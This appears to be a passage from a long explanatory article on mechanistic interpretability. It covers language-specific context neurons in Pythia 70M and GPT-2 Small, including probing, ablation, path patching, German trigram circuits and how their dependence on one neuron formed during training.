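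Some of the uncertainty comes from the labelled text. All the natural-language passages are parliamentary proceedings, so a neuron for French political speech could be mistaken for a neuron for French. The code passages include licences and comments, and HTML and XML files can be mostly plain text. The researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each code passage to avoid some of this text, but the probes still did worst on HTML and XML.

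The proportions in a test set can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. Suppose a neuron fires on every French token and on one in 1,000 others. In a test set that is one-ninth French, about 99% of its activations are on French. In text where only one token in 1,000 is French, about 50% are. Similarly, a neuron that the team found when probing for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The others were on section titles, so the neuron was coherent but its label was too narrow.

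Rare exceptions are even harder to rule out. Gurnee and colleagues think the context neurons are monosemantic, but they regard proof as extremely difficult. Proving this for the French neuron would require a precise definition of French and a search through billions of tokens for anything else that activates the neuron.

A probe also shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with a feature, not that the model uses the neuron. The team had found single neurons that track whether a person is alive, and others for gender and occupation. When they switched these off one at a time, the model's ability to classify people barely declined. The model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may have compensated. There is stronger evidence that the model uses the French neuron, because removing it from the 70M model clearly hurt performance.

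### Single-neuron detectors in later work

Context neurons also occur in GPT-2 models. Gurnee and a partly different team looked for neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that 30 of these recurring neurons are context neurons, although many of the 30 respond to all non-English text rather than to one language.

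The best recent confirmation comes from a larger model, Pythia 6.9B. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons with matching activation patterns in independently trained models, and one such neuron in this model seemed to respond to JavaScript. They used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens, and achieved an F1 of 0.98. When they trained a version of GPT-2 further on the selected functions, it predicted new JavaScript almost exactly as well as when they trained it on the true JavaScript set.

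They ran the same test on a second neuron from the same layer, one without a match in the other models. Its strongest activations in the Pile had also looked like JavaScript, but its F1 was 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection. It seems to respond to web programming more broadly. A single neuron in a model of this size can therefore be an excellent context detector, but its top examples aren't enough to show that it is. The experiment does not show how much Pythia 6.9B relies on the first neuron. The ablation figure above suggests that it may rely very little on any single neuron.

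Neurons that separate the uses of one word may be uncommon. Ait Hou and Hwa examined GPT-2 neurons that respond to a particular word form and found that 67.3% were insensitive to its meaning, while only 0.1% clearly selected one meaning. Switching off the neurons selective for one meaning mainly hurt predictions where the word had that meaning. These were different meanings of a word within English, so the result does not directly contradict the behaviour of the Go neuron on "return". It does suggest that most neurons that respond to a word do not distinguish its meanings, and that other neurons do.

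In larger models, researchers now mostly look for groups of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) measures how often each neuron fires in each language and computes the entropy of the resulting distribution. A neuron that fires only in French has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in every language has the maximum. It then keeps the 1% to 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, subject to further checks on how strongly they fire. In a model with as many neurons as Pythia 6.9B, that would be roughly 5,000 to 26,000 neurons across all languages.

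*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that this approach identified specialized neurons for most languages in Llama 3.1 but not for Java or C#, which the model represents much like other programming languages. Models may develop specialized neurons only for distinctive contexts.

Groups of neurons that researchers select by activation can affect a model's performance. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes setting such groups to 0 in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Removing the neurons for one culture did the most harm to performance on text about that culture, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. *CRANE* (2026) counts a set of neurons as specific to a language only if disturbing it harms performance in that language disproportionately. The French neuron in Pythia 70M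 would probably meet this standard on its own.

Neurons can still be used to explain models of this size, provided the explanation includes enough of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for nearly all of its preference for the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. This explanation is as compact as one that uses sparse-autoencoder features.

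The signal may still exist as a direction across many neurons when no single neuron or small group stands out. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained a small recurrent network on several cognitive tasks. They could disable one task without harming another by removing suitable combinations of directions, but not by removing individual neurons. They also found separate directions for syntax and meaning in language models, but there they tested only which sentences ended up close together and did not remove anything. So a failed k = 1 probe for a context is weak evidence that a model does not track it.

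## The German neuron in Pythia 70M and the word sequences that depend on it

Removing a context neuron raises the loss on text from that context, but the increase doesn't show which parts of the model use the neuron. To investigate this for a German neuron in Pythia 70M, Quirke and colleagues measured how much of the neuron's effect reaches the output directly and how much passes through later layers. They also found short German sequences that the model predicts much worse without the neuron.

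### Finding the neuron

The neuron is L3N669, neuron 669 in layer 3. Layers are numbered from 0, so this is the fourth of six layers, and only layers 4 and 5 can use its output.

The team found the German neuron with a sparse probe limited to one neuron. They collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text for every neuron in the model, all from the European Parliament proceedings in the Pile. They fitted the probe's cutoff on a random 16,000 of these and tested it on the other 4,000. These appear to be activations on single tokens, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over whole passages. Using single tokens makes the test harder, because averaging reduces the effect of any one odd token.

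L3N669 had the highest F1 score of any neuron, 0.97. The paper reports this score at checkpoint 30 of the model's 154 saved checkpoints, after a steady rise. If precision and recall were equal, the neuron would miss about 3 in 100 German activations and wrongly flag about 3 in 100 English ones.

The test compares German and English parliamentary speech, so it can rule out a neuron for politics but not one that responds to everything except English, as many context neurons in GPT-2 models do. The label "German" therefore also depends on the earlier probes by Gurnee and colleagues, which compared each language with eight others. Neither test shows how the neuron behaves on German novels or web pages.

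### Setting it to its English average

To measure how much the model relies on L3N669, the researchers used mean ablation, replacing the neuron's activation on every token with its average over English text.

Gurnee and colleagues had instead set their French neuron to 0. But a neuron's resting activation may not be 0, and later layers can depend on that activation as a constant. Setting the neuron to 0 removes this constant along with the information about language, while setting it to its average on English text keeps the constant.

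The choice of reference text also matters. If a neuron averages 4 on German and −0.1 on English, its average over an equal mix is 1.95, so ablating to that value would leave about half of the German signal in place. Ablating to the English average would remove nearly all of it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablation to 0 and ablation to a dataset average as different doses of one intervention, and cites earlier work in which the choice of ablation changed which components seemed responsible for a behavior.

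In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 raised the loss on German text by over 10%. If the loss started at 3, a 10% rise would reduce the probability of the correct token by about 26% on a typical token. The increase in loss is close to the 8% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for a French neuron in the same model, though the two ablations differ.

At some point in training, 229 neurons were good detectors, with an F1 of at least 0.85, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

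### Two routes to the output

The paper does not print any of the German trigrams it studied, so this example uses "Damen und Herren" ("ladies and gentlemen") instead and treats each word as one token. The model is given German text ending in "Damen und" and has to predict "Herren".

Attention heads in the early layers bring information about the preceding words, including "Damen", to the token "und". By layer 3, the residual stream contains enough evidence of German to activate L3N669, which adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream.

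Part of this vector's effect is direct. When the model converts the final stream into token scores, the vector raises some scores and lowers others. The proportions are the same whatever words came before, so this direct effect can favor "Herren" because it is German, but not because it follows "Damen und".

The rest of the effect is indirect. The vector changes the inputs of attention heads and neurons in layers 4 and 5, and their outputs change the scores. These components can combine the German signal with the signal for "Damen und" and raise the score of "Herren" in particular. Quirke and colleagues call this combination a contextual n-gram.

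To separate direct from indirect effects, Quirke and colleagues followed the approach that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described in *The Hydra Effect*. It involves running the model twice and patching, or overwriting some activations in the second run with ones saved from the first.

To measure the direct effect:

1. Run the model normally and save the activations of layers 4 and 5.
2. Run it again with L3N669 at its English average, and overwrite layers 4 and 5 with the saved activations.

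The later layers now behave as if L3N669 were still signalling German, so any rise in loss comes from the neuron's own contribution to the scores.

To measure the indirect effect:

1. Run the model with L3N669 at its English average and save the activations of layers 4 and 5.
2. Run it again with L3N669 left alone, and overwrite layers 4 and 5 with the saved activations.

This time the neuron makes its usual contribution to the scores, but the later layers behave as if it had not detected German.

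As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two candidates for the next token, and "Herren" scores 2 points higher than the other. L3N669 contributes 0.2 points of this lead directly and 0.8 through later layers, and everything else contributes the remaining 1.

| Run | Neuron's own output | Layers 4 and 5 | Lead | Probability of "Herren" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | as in German | as in German | 2.0 | 88% | 0.127 |
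| Direct effect | English average | as in German | 1.8 | 86% | 0.153 |
| Indirect effect | as in German | as after ablation | 1.2 | 77% | 0.263 |
| Full ablation | English average | as after ablation | 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |

The full ablation adds 0.186 to the loss, more than the sum of the direct effect (0.026) and the indirect effect (0.136). Although the contributions to the score add up exactly in this example, the increases in loss do not, because each further cut in the lead raises the loss by more than the one before. Stating what percentage of a neuron's effect on the loss is indirect can therefore be misleading.

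Quirke and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects both raised the loss substantially on ordinary German text, but that the indirect effect accounted for most of the increase on their selected trigrams.

### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers often did the opposite in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top prediction, did so less when an earlier layer no longer supported it. As a result, ablating a layer often did less damage than the layer's direct effect would suggest.

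*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. If ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The paper distinguishes this self-repair from "downstream breakage", in which later components perform worse because of the ablation.

The later layers increase the damage from ablating the German neuron, L3N669, so its indirect effect is breakage overall. Some of these layers may still compensate for part of the damage. The measured effect is net of any compensation, so individual components could depend on the neuron more than the measurement suggests.

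Setting L3N669 to its English average in German text could make the model worse at completing the trigrams even if the later layers don't normally use the German signal. The model rarely encounters German text with the neuron at that level, and the later layers may simply handle it badly. This is less of a concern than it would be with an extreme value, since the English average is an ordinary value for the neuron. It would help to also raise the neuron to its German average in English text and see whether the model becomes better at completing the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues report only the effects of removing the signal.

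### Boosting common German words

To see what the neuron does directly, the team used direct logit attribution. Logits are the token scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The unembedding matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the attribution for a token t is the dot product

**v** · **U**ₜ

where **v** is the neuron's output vector and **U**ₜ is the token's vector. This is the same calculation as the shift in a target neuron's pre-activation, with a token in place of the target. It uses only the model's weights and leaves out the neuron's activation and the LayerNorm scale, so the result does not depend on any particular text.

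The researchers took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language's parliamentary text. They removed tokens without letters, such as numbers and punctuation, and tokens frequent in both languages. This left 188 tokens per language. On average, L3N669 strongly raised the German tokens and left the English ones almost unchanged.

The German neuron can make English tokens less likely by raising the scores of German tokens, without lowering the English scores, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose the model would otherwise give the common German tokens a combined probability of 60%. Raising all their scores by 0.5 would increase this to 71%, and every other token would become less likely.

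This role is useful even if no later neuron uses L3N669's output, so the 10% rise in loss is not by itself evidence that L3N669 affects other neurons. That evidence has to come from the indirect effect.

### How the team chose the trigrams

To find out what the later layers do with the signal, the team searched for places in the text where ablating L3N669 caused a large increase in loss through its indirect effect. This alone did not always produce interesting sequences, so they kept only trigrams that met three further conditions:

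- ablating the neuron raised the loss a lot overall
- the loss was low when the neuron was intact
- the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

A sequence that passes these filters might still depend on the rest of its sentence. For example, a model could predict "Herren" because the earlier text resembles the opening of a speech, not because of the words "Damen und". To rule this out, the researchers tested each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. The random tokens indicate German but form no sentence. With 10⁴⁰ possible strings, the ones in the test almost certainly never appeared in the training data. If the model still predicts the trigram well, it must be using the trigram's own tokens and the general evidence of German.

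The final set had 189 trigrams. In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on them, and most of the increase again came through later layers. Doubling the loss squares the probability of the correct token, so a probability of 80% would fall to 64%.

The percentage increase in loss is about ten times as large for the trigrams as the 10% for German text in general, but the two percentages are relative to different starting losses. The researchers chose trigrams with a low loss. If a trigram starts at 0.2 and ordinary German text starts at 3, doubling the trigram's loss adds 0.2, while a 10% rise for ordinary text adds 0.3. With these illustrative starting losses, the neuron would matter slightly less for the trigram than for an average German token.

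### What the selection rules out

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked sequences for which the German neuron matters, and they make no claim about n-grams in general. Their results show that some German trigrams depend on the neuron, but not that a typical one does. Estimating how many do would require counting the trigrams that failed the filters or randomly sampling common ones.

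The selection also affects the finding that the effect on trigrams is mostly indirect. The team had already discarded trigrams whose direct effect was larger than the indirect effect, so this result was likely from the start. The size of the increase has a similar problem, since the team kept only trigrams with a large increase. The tests on random tokens only partly solve this. They show that the dependence is not an accident of one sentence, but the team also used them to filter the trigrams, so the final set includes only those that passed.

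The better evidence that later layers use the neuron comes from ordinary German text, which the team did not select in this way. The indirect effect was large there too, but it includes everything that layers 4 and 5 do with the German signal, and contextual trigrams may be only a small part of that. The researchers are confident that predicting contextual n-grams is an important function of L3N669, but they are unsure whether the neuron is also part of other circuits. Quirke and colleagues are similarly cautious in their workshop abstract, where they write that "one role of this neuron is to unlock" these sequences.

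### Does the German neuron modulate polysemantic neurons?

The context neuron almost certainly modulates polysemantic neurons in a weak sense, because when active it shifts almost every later neuron a little, and many of the neurons in layers 4 and 5 are probably polysemantic. The study makes plausible, but does not show, the more interesting claim that the German signal determines whether a neuron with several meanings fires, and that the model benefits from this.

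The paper's abstract describes late-layer neurons that recognise and continue common German n-grams and activate only if the German neuron is active, but the paper does not identify any of them individually. Its main results are changes in loss, which do not show which neurons stopped firing. The indirect effect also includes the attention heads in layers 4 and 5. The German signal might affect which earlier token a head copies from, and that could change the prediction even if no late neuron activates only when the German neuron is active.

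Even if the whole effect passes through neurons, the German detectors might not change. L3N669 might normally suppress late neurons that promote English continuations. Ablating it would then let those neurons fire, and the tokens they promote would compete with "Herren". The neurons that recognise "Damen und" could be exactly as active as before, but the loss would still rise, and the patched runs would still show the rise coming through later layers.

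The abstract also seems to conflict with the point that these sequences do not correspond to individual neurons. Quirke and colleagues make this point only in parentheses, in a comparison with earlier work on MLP layers.

The two statements are compatible if groups of late neurons recognise each trigram together. For example, "Damen und" might slightly activate 30 neurons, many of which also help recognise other sequences. The German neuron would then shift whole groups at once. Layers 4 and 5 have only 4,096 neurons in total, and German surely has more common short sequences than that, so some sharing seems likely. This comparison is probably the best argument that the targets are polysemantic.

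This argument is untested. The paper gives no results on what else any late neuron responds to, so it is unclear whether the neurons involved in a German trigram also respond to, for example, program code. They might all respond only to several German sequences. In that case, the German signal could stop them from activating in other languages but could not help to distinguish those sequences from one another.

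Neuron 111, the best-documented polysemantic neuron in this model, cannot be a target either, because it is in layer 1.

### What a more complete test would involve

Work on subject-verb agreement offers an example of the kind of evidence that is missing here. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces the output of one attention head into particular later neurons by taking its dot product with their input weights. One of these, a gated neuron numbered 1138 in MLP layer 17, is active only when the subject is plural. The head's output has a positive dot product with the neuron's gate weights for plural subjects, which opens the gate, and a negative one for singular subjects, which keeps it closed. When the gate is open, the neuron's activation is negative because the head's output has a negative dot product with the neuron's other input vector. The paper also lists the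 tokens that this negative activation promotes.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies neurons at both ends of a similar pathway in Pythia 1B. Ten neurons at the subject's position pass on whether it is singular or plural. An attention head carries this information, along what is effectively a single dimension, to the position where the model predicts the verb. Eight later neurons then control which verb form gets the higher probability. The account covers only the pathway through this one head, but it names specific neurons, so other researchers can test it.

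Researchers could do the same for L3N669 with little computation, since only 4,096 neurons come after it. The dot product of its output vector with each of their input vectors would give the direct shifts. Researchers could then record the activations of the most strongly shifted neurons on the trigrams, with and without the German signal, to see whether they cross the threshold. Running those neurons over a wide range of text would show whether they are polysemantic. Finally, fixing only their activations at their post-ablation values would show how much of the indirect effect they explain.

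### Later evidence

There appears to be no published replication of the contextual trigram circuit. The code repository *llm-context-neurons*, by wesg52, replicates the earlier step of finding context neurons in Pythia models, and lists the ten most predictive neurons for each European language and each part of the Pile in its data. This replication is not independent, because it comes from the team behind the original probing study. It also does not test how later layers use these neurons.

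Studies of larger models suggest that L3N669 may be unusual in how much it does alone. In a model that had to produce antonyms in several languages, Arora and colleagues found many language-specific neurons, including one for Arabic grammatical forms in religious or formal text, but no single neuron that controlled the output language. They suggest that different neurons may handle different parts of the processing, such as producing one part of speech in one language. As far as the ablation shows, L3N669 does not control the output language of Pythia 70M either, because the model still predicts German fairly well after its loss rises by 10%.

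*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that neurons specific to a culture but not to its language accounted for about 76% of the damage from ablating all the culture-specific neurons. A neuron that appears to detect German in parliamentary text might therefore be responding partly to subjects that German speakers discuss, although the matched English speeches make this less likely for L3N669.

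*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that ten independent training runs of Pythia 70M, each with a different random seed, are publicly available. Researchers could therefore attempt a direct replication without training a new model. They could test whether training regularly produces one dominant German neuron and trigrams that depend on it, or whether this happened by chance in the run that Quirke and colleagues studied. Neuron 669 in layer 3 would have no special significance in the other runs, so researchers would have to probe each one for German neurons.

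## How the dependence on the German neuron formed during training

The fully trained Pythia 70M relies heavily on L3N669 to predict the selected German trigrams, but early in training it could predict them without that neuron. Quirke and colleagues traced the change by repeating their measurements on the model's saved checkpoints.

### The timeline

The paper dates events by checkpoint number, but the checkpoints are not evenly spaced through training. Biderman and colleagues saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Counting from 0, checkpoint 10 is step 512, and each later checkpoint k is step 1,000 × (k − 10). Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens.

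| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens read | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | Around here, the model learns almost all the trigrams, and many German neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | L3N669 has reached an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10 billion | Most of the other German neurons have lost the role |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
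| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; before this, ablating it has a negligible effect on the trigrams |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 billion | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

Quirke and colleagues do not say whether they number the checkpoints from 0 or 1. If they number them from 1, checkpoint 10 is step 256 and the later events in the table happened 1,000 steps earlier than listed, but the order of events is the same.

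At step 10,000, L3N669 already detected German well, but the model barely used it. With the same illustrative starting loss of 3, a 0.4% increase would lower the probability of the correct token by only about 1%.

Selection accounts for part of the rise on the trigrams. The team chose trigrams that depend on the neuron, apparently as measured in the fully trained model. Even if each trigram's dependence had drifted at random during training, choosing the ones that ended high would have produced a rising curve. This selection does not affect the rise on ordinary German text.

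### Joining two working parts

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one built from components that already existed. Before the circuit formed, the German detector helped partly by raising the scores of common German words, and the n-gram components helped by raising the scores of likely continuations.

The workshop abstract of the same study calls this a "hierarchical feature" instead. It also describes the German neuron as forming gradually, while the full paper reports that it formed mostly during the early jump. Both descriptions could fit a neuron that reached an F1 of 0.9 by step 3,000 and took another 17,000 steps to reach 0.97.

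The arithmetic of training gives one reason why the connection might come last. Training adjusts a target neuron's input vector **w** in whatever direction reduces the loss. The German neuron's contribution to that adjustment is proportional to

g (a / s) **v**

where a, s and **v** are the neuron's activation, the LayerNorm scale and the neuron's output vector, as before, and g is the rate at which the loss would fall if the target's pre-activation rose. Until the neuron detects German, a has no consistent relation to the language of the text, so these adjustments do not build a German connection. Once the model predicts a trigram well, g is small on that trigram because there is little loss left to remove. The connection may therefore grow slowly even with both parts in place. This is only a rough guide, since Pythia's optimiser rescales the adjustments, and the study did not measure them.

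### What the model might gain

The loss on the trigrams improved only marginally after the early jump, even as the model's predictions of them grew more dependent on L3N669. This is puzzling because training is supposed to reduce the loss, and the new connection did not visibly help the model predict these trigrams.

Quirke and colleagues speculate, without having tested it, that the connection reduces interference, because requiring German context would block many partial matches from unrelated text.

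The hypothesis would explain why the trigram loss stayed flat. Take the earlier example of a target neuron that receives 3 from a trigram and 2.5 from some unrelated English text. Suppose that during training its bias falls while the shift from the German neuron grows by the same amount. The last three columns give the target's output:

| Stage | Bias | Shift in German | Trigram in German | Trigram in German, neuron ablated | Unrelated English text |
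|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | −2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Midway | −3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| After joining | −4 | 2 | 0.84 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

The response to the trigram never changes during training, but it comes to depend on the German neuron. The benefit of this dependence appears only on English text, which a dataset of German trigrams does not include.

However, the same changes could happen without any benefit. Because the trigram's prediction is equally good at every stage, random drift could move the model from the first row to the last. Weight decay could too, since it pulls weights towards 0 during training and might favor spreading the input over several sources. To support the interference hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the false matches directly.

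They could do much of this with the existing checkpoints:

1. Find English passages where layers 4 and 5 wrongly raise the score of a trigram's last token.
2. Measure these false boosts at each checkpoint. They should shrink as the trigram comes to depend on L3N669, and shrink less for equally common German trigrams that never do.
3. In the final model, run the same passages with layers 4 and 5 receiving the neuron's German average, while its direct contribution to the scores stays at its normal level. The false boosts should return, and by more than when those layers receive a random vector of the same size.

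A stronger test would resume training from step 10,000 with layers 4 and 5 always receiving the neuron's average value on English text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict the trigrams but keep more of its false matches, unless another neuron takes over the role. Continuing to step 90,000 would take roughly 285 GPU-hours, based on the 510 that Biderman and colleagues report for the whole 70M run.

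### The German neurons that disappeared

About 2% of the model's neurons (229, including L3N669) detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at one or more checkpoints. Most of them began detecting German around step 512 and stopped by step 5,000.

On a test set that is half German, a probe that labels everything German scores an F1 of 0.67, so 0.85 is a modest score. A neuron with precision and recall of 0.85 gets about 15 in 100 activations wrong, so many of the 229 neurons were rough detectors compared with L3N669.

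Ablating most of these neurons made no noticeable difference, so Quirke and colleagues do not know why the model learned them. But they measured the effect of ablation only at every tenth checkpoint. If a neuron detected German only between checkpoints 10 and 15, they would have measured its effect at checkpoint 10 (step 512) and not again until checkpoint 20 (step 10,000), when it no longer detected German. They could have missed a brief period in between when the neuron was useful.

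Step 512 may also be too early for an ablation to show much. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the unembedding matrix in larger Pythia models reorganises mainly between steps 512 and about 1,600. Until then, the model can hold information that does not yet affect its outputs. At step 512 in Pythia 6.9B, for example, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose the verb form no more accurately than chance. The early German neurons might similarly have carried information that the unembedding could not yet use. This would not explain why ablating L3N669 had so little effect at step 10,000, long after the reorganisation.

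Another possibility is that German is one of the first things worth detecting. Early in training, language models mostly predict words by their overall frequency, and knowing which language a text is in greatly improves those predictions. Many neurons might learn to detect German before they specialize in something else. No one seems to have tested this for the 229 neurons.

Quirke and colleagues compare the German neurons with neurons that Ranadive and colleagues found in image classifiers. Those neurons each respond to one class of image and, like most of the German neurons, form early in training and later disappear. Ablation shows that their importance rises and then falls. Most of the German neurons never seemed to matter, but a few survived and became more important.

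### The learning-rate warm-up

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that the early jump may be partly due to Pythia's learning rate warm-up. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises linearly over the first 1,430 steps and has reached only 36% of its peak at step 512. During the warm-up, the sum of all learning rates so far grows with the square of the step number, so it quadruples between steps 256 and 512. A change that would be fairly smooth at a constant learning rate could therefore look abrupt.

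*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for it. The paper compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, including 70M. The rate at which the models' internal representations changed roughly followed the learning rate and peaked around step 2,000, soon after the warm-up ended. Most measures of ability began to improve around step 1,000 in all the runs, so the timing does not depend on the random seed. The warm-up could still be the cause, because all the runs used the same schedule.

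Other evidence suggests that a jump can happen before the warm-up ends. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measures of the internal states in Pythia 1.4B's deep layers changed abruptly between steps 256 and 512. But the learning rate was still rising then, so it could have influenced the change.

He and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, by training several models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up to 715 steps did not detectably change when the unembedding developed, but their checkpoints were mostly a factor of two apart. Raising the unembedding's learning rate fourfold made it develop only one checkpoint earlier, so the twofold increase in learning rate from a shorter warm-up might well have had an effect too small to see. They also ran each condition only once and did not test n-grams.

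The learning rate probably affects how fast the early jump happens, but it is still unknown whether the jump would happen without the warm-up. Training Pythia 70M with several warm-up lengths, and tracking the trigrams and German neurons in each run, would help settle this. The same doubt does not apply to the later growth in dependence on L3N669, because it happened after the warm-up, while the learning rate was falling.

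### Do abilities arrive in jumps?

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model of neural scaling, in which a model's abilities consist of discrete parts that it learns in short transitions. The trigrams and German detection seem to fit this model, but the slow growth of the connection between them does not. Quirke and colleagues say their results complicate the quantization model, but they do not claim to refute it.

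The median could rise smoothly even if each of the 189 trigrams became dependent on L3N669 suddenly, if they did so at different times. Plotting each trigram separately could show whether this happened. The quantization model may also not apply here, since it concerns abilities that lower the loss, and this connection had no visible effect on the loss when it formed.

Whether these changes look sudden or gradual also depends on the time scale. The early jump might run from about step 256 to step 2,000, a factor of 8. The neuron's importance on German text grew between steps 10,000 and 90,000, a factor of 9. The two changes take about equally long on a logarithmic scale, but the later one takes 46 times as long on a linear scale. Numbering the checkpoints in order mixes the two scales, because their spacing switches from powers of two to even steps at almost exactly the point where the jump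 occurs.

The saved checkpoints are too sparse to show the shape of the jump, with none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The original Pythia 160M checkpoints were also too sparse to resolve a period when the model did worse than chance on a test involving names, so *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* provides a new run saved every 50 steps through an early transition. A similar run of the 70M model could show whether trigrams and German detection appear at the same time.

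### Learning longer sequences over time

The early part of the timeline fits a broader pattern. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 model checkpoints with n-gram statistics. For each n from 1 to 5, they estimated how likely a word was given the n − 1 words before it, then correlated this with the probability the model gave the word. During training, the correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words.

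The order was the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in GPT-2 models trained on other data, and in two kinds of non-transformer language model. The order is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Pythia's training, though the study did not vary the warm-up. Smaller models also stayed closer to the statistics of short sequences, perhaps because they have less capacity for anything more complex.

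The German circuit uses single-word frequencies when it boosts common German words, and three-word sequences when it completes "Damen und". Making that completion depend on whether the text is German adds information from much further back, compressed into one signal about the language. This differs from learning a longer n-gram, which would need the exact earlier words.

Michaelov and colleagues would probably not have detected this last change. They tested only English words and examined predictions, which can stay the same while the circuit producing them changes. To look for a change in behavior, researchers could compare Pythia's predictions on German text at different checkpoints with n-gram statistics from German alone and from the whole Pile. The two sets of statistics would differ for short sequences that occur in several languages, and the comparison would show when the model began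 to favor the German ones.

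## First-layer context neurons in GPT-2 Small, found from the weights

The German neuron in Pythia 70M receives input shaped by several sets of attention heads and neurons. GPT-2 Small has context neurons in its first layer, with only one set of attention heads before them. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, showed that the contextual part of their input is simple enough to estimate from the model's weights and six numbers measured on a single text. The same calculation also shows how context can reach a neuron without any earlier context neuron.

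### Splitting attention into position and content

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at every token so far. Each token's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by a constant. The head then applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, giving attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average, using these weights, of another vector computed at each token.

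GPT-2 starts each token's residual stream as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. If a first-layer key were exactly the sum of a position part and a content part, each score would also be a sum. Since e raised to a sum is a product, the attention to position i would be:

attention(i) = pos(i) × content(xᵢ) / D

D = Σ pos(j) × content(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i. Gibson calls pos the positional kernel, which is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. The content factor is larger for tokens that attract more of the head's attention. Because the positional kernel, like any attention pattern, adds up to 1, the softmax denominator D is a weighted average of the content factors in the text.

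For example, suppose there are only two tokens, with kernel values of 0.6 and 0.4 and content factors of 1 and 2. The products are 0.6 and 0.8, so D is 1.4, and 43% of the head's attention goes to the first token and 57% to the second.

In the real model, LayerNorm divides each token's stream by a number that depends on both the token and its position, so the key is not exactly the sum of a token part and a position part. But because the token vectors are nearly perpendicular to the position vectors, and the length of the position vectors changes slowly along the text, Gibson could estimate the divisor separately for each part. He also measured the position part relative to the current position, which makes it small for nearby tokens. Most first-layer heads put most of their attention on these tokens, so errors in scaling the position part matter least there.

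Gibson tested the split by comparing the approximate attention patterns with the true ones on 100 random web texts. The total variation distance between them was typically about 0.05, which means the approximation put about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions. In the worst case, that 5% would move from the token that lowers a neuron's input most to the one that raises it most, but this is unlikely for a neuron that adds up evidence from many tokens.

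### Why some denominators stay nearly constant

The first-layer heads have three kinds of kernel. Some heads attend mostly to the last few tokens, some attend about equally to the whole text, and others have a kernel that decays slowly. Heads of the first kind can help join pieces of words, a process that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) studies with a similar split of GPT-2's first attention layer. Gibson's method uses six of the slowly decaying heads, numbers 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, whose kernels fall off roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens.

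The attention formula is awkward to use because D depends on every token in the text. If D were a constant, each token's contribution could be worked out separately. For the six heads it is close to one, because it averages over many tokens. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of D would be approximately:

variance of D = (Σ pos(i)²) × variance of content

A head that attends equally to m tokens has Σ pos(i)² = 1/m. An exponential kernel with a decay length of 50 tokens gives about 1/100, the same as an equal average over 100 tokens. If the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, D has a standard deviation of 0.22 for a head that averages the last five tokens and 0.05 for the exponential kernel. By Chebyshev's inequality, D for the exponential kernel differs from its mean by more than 20% at most about 6% of the time.

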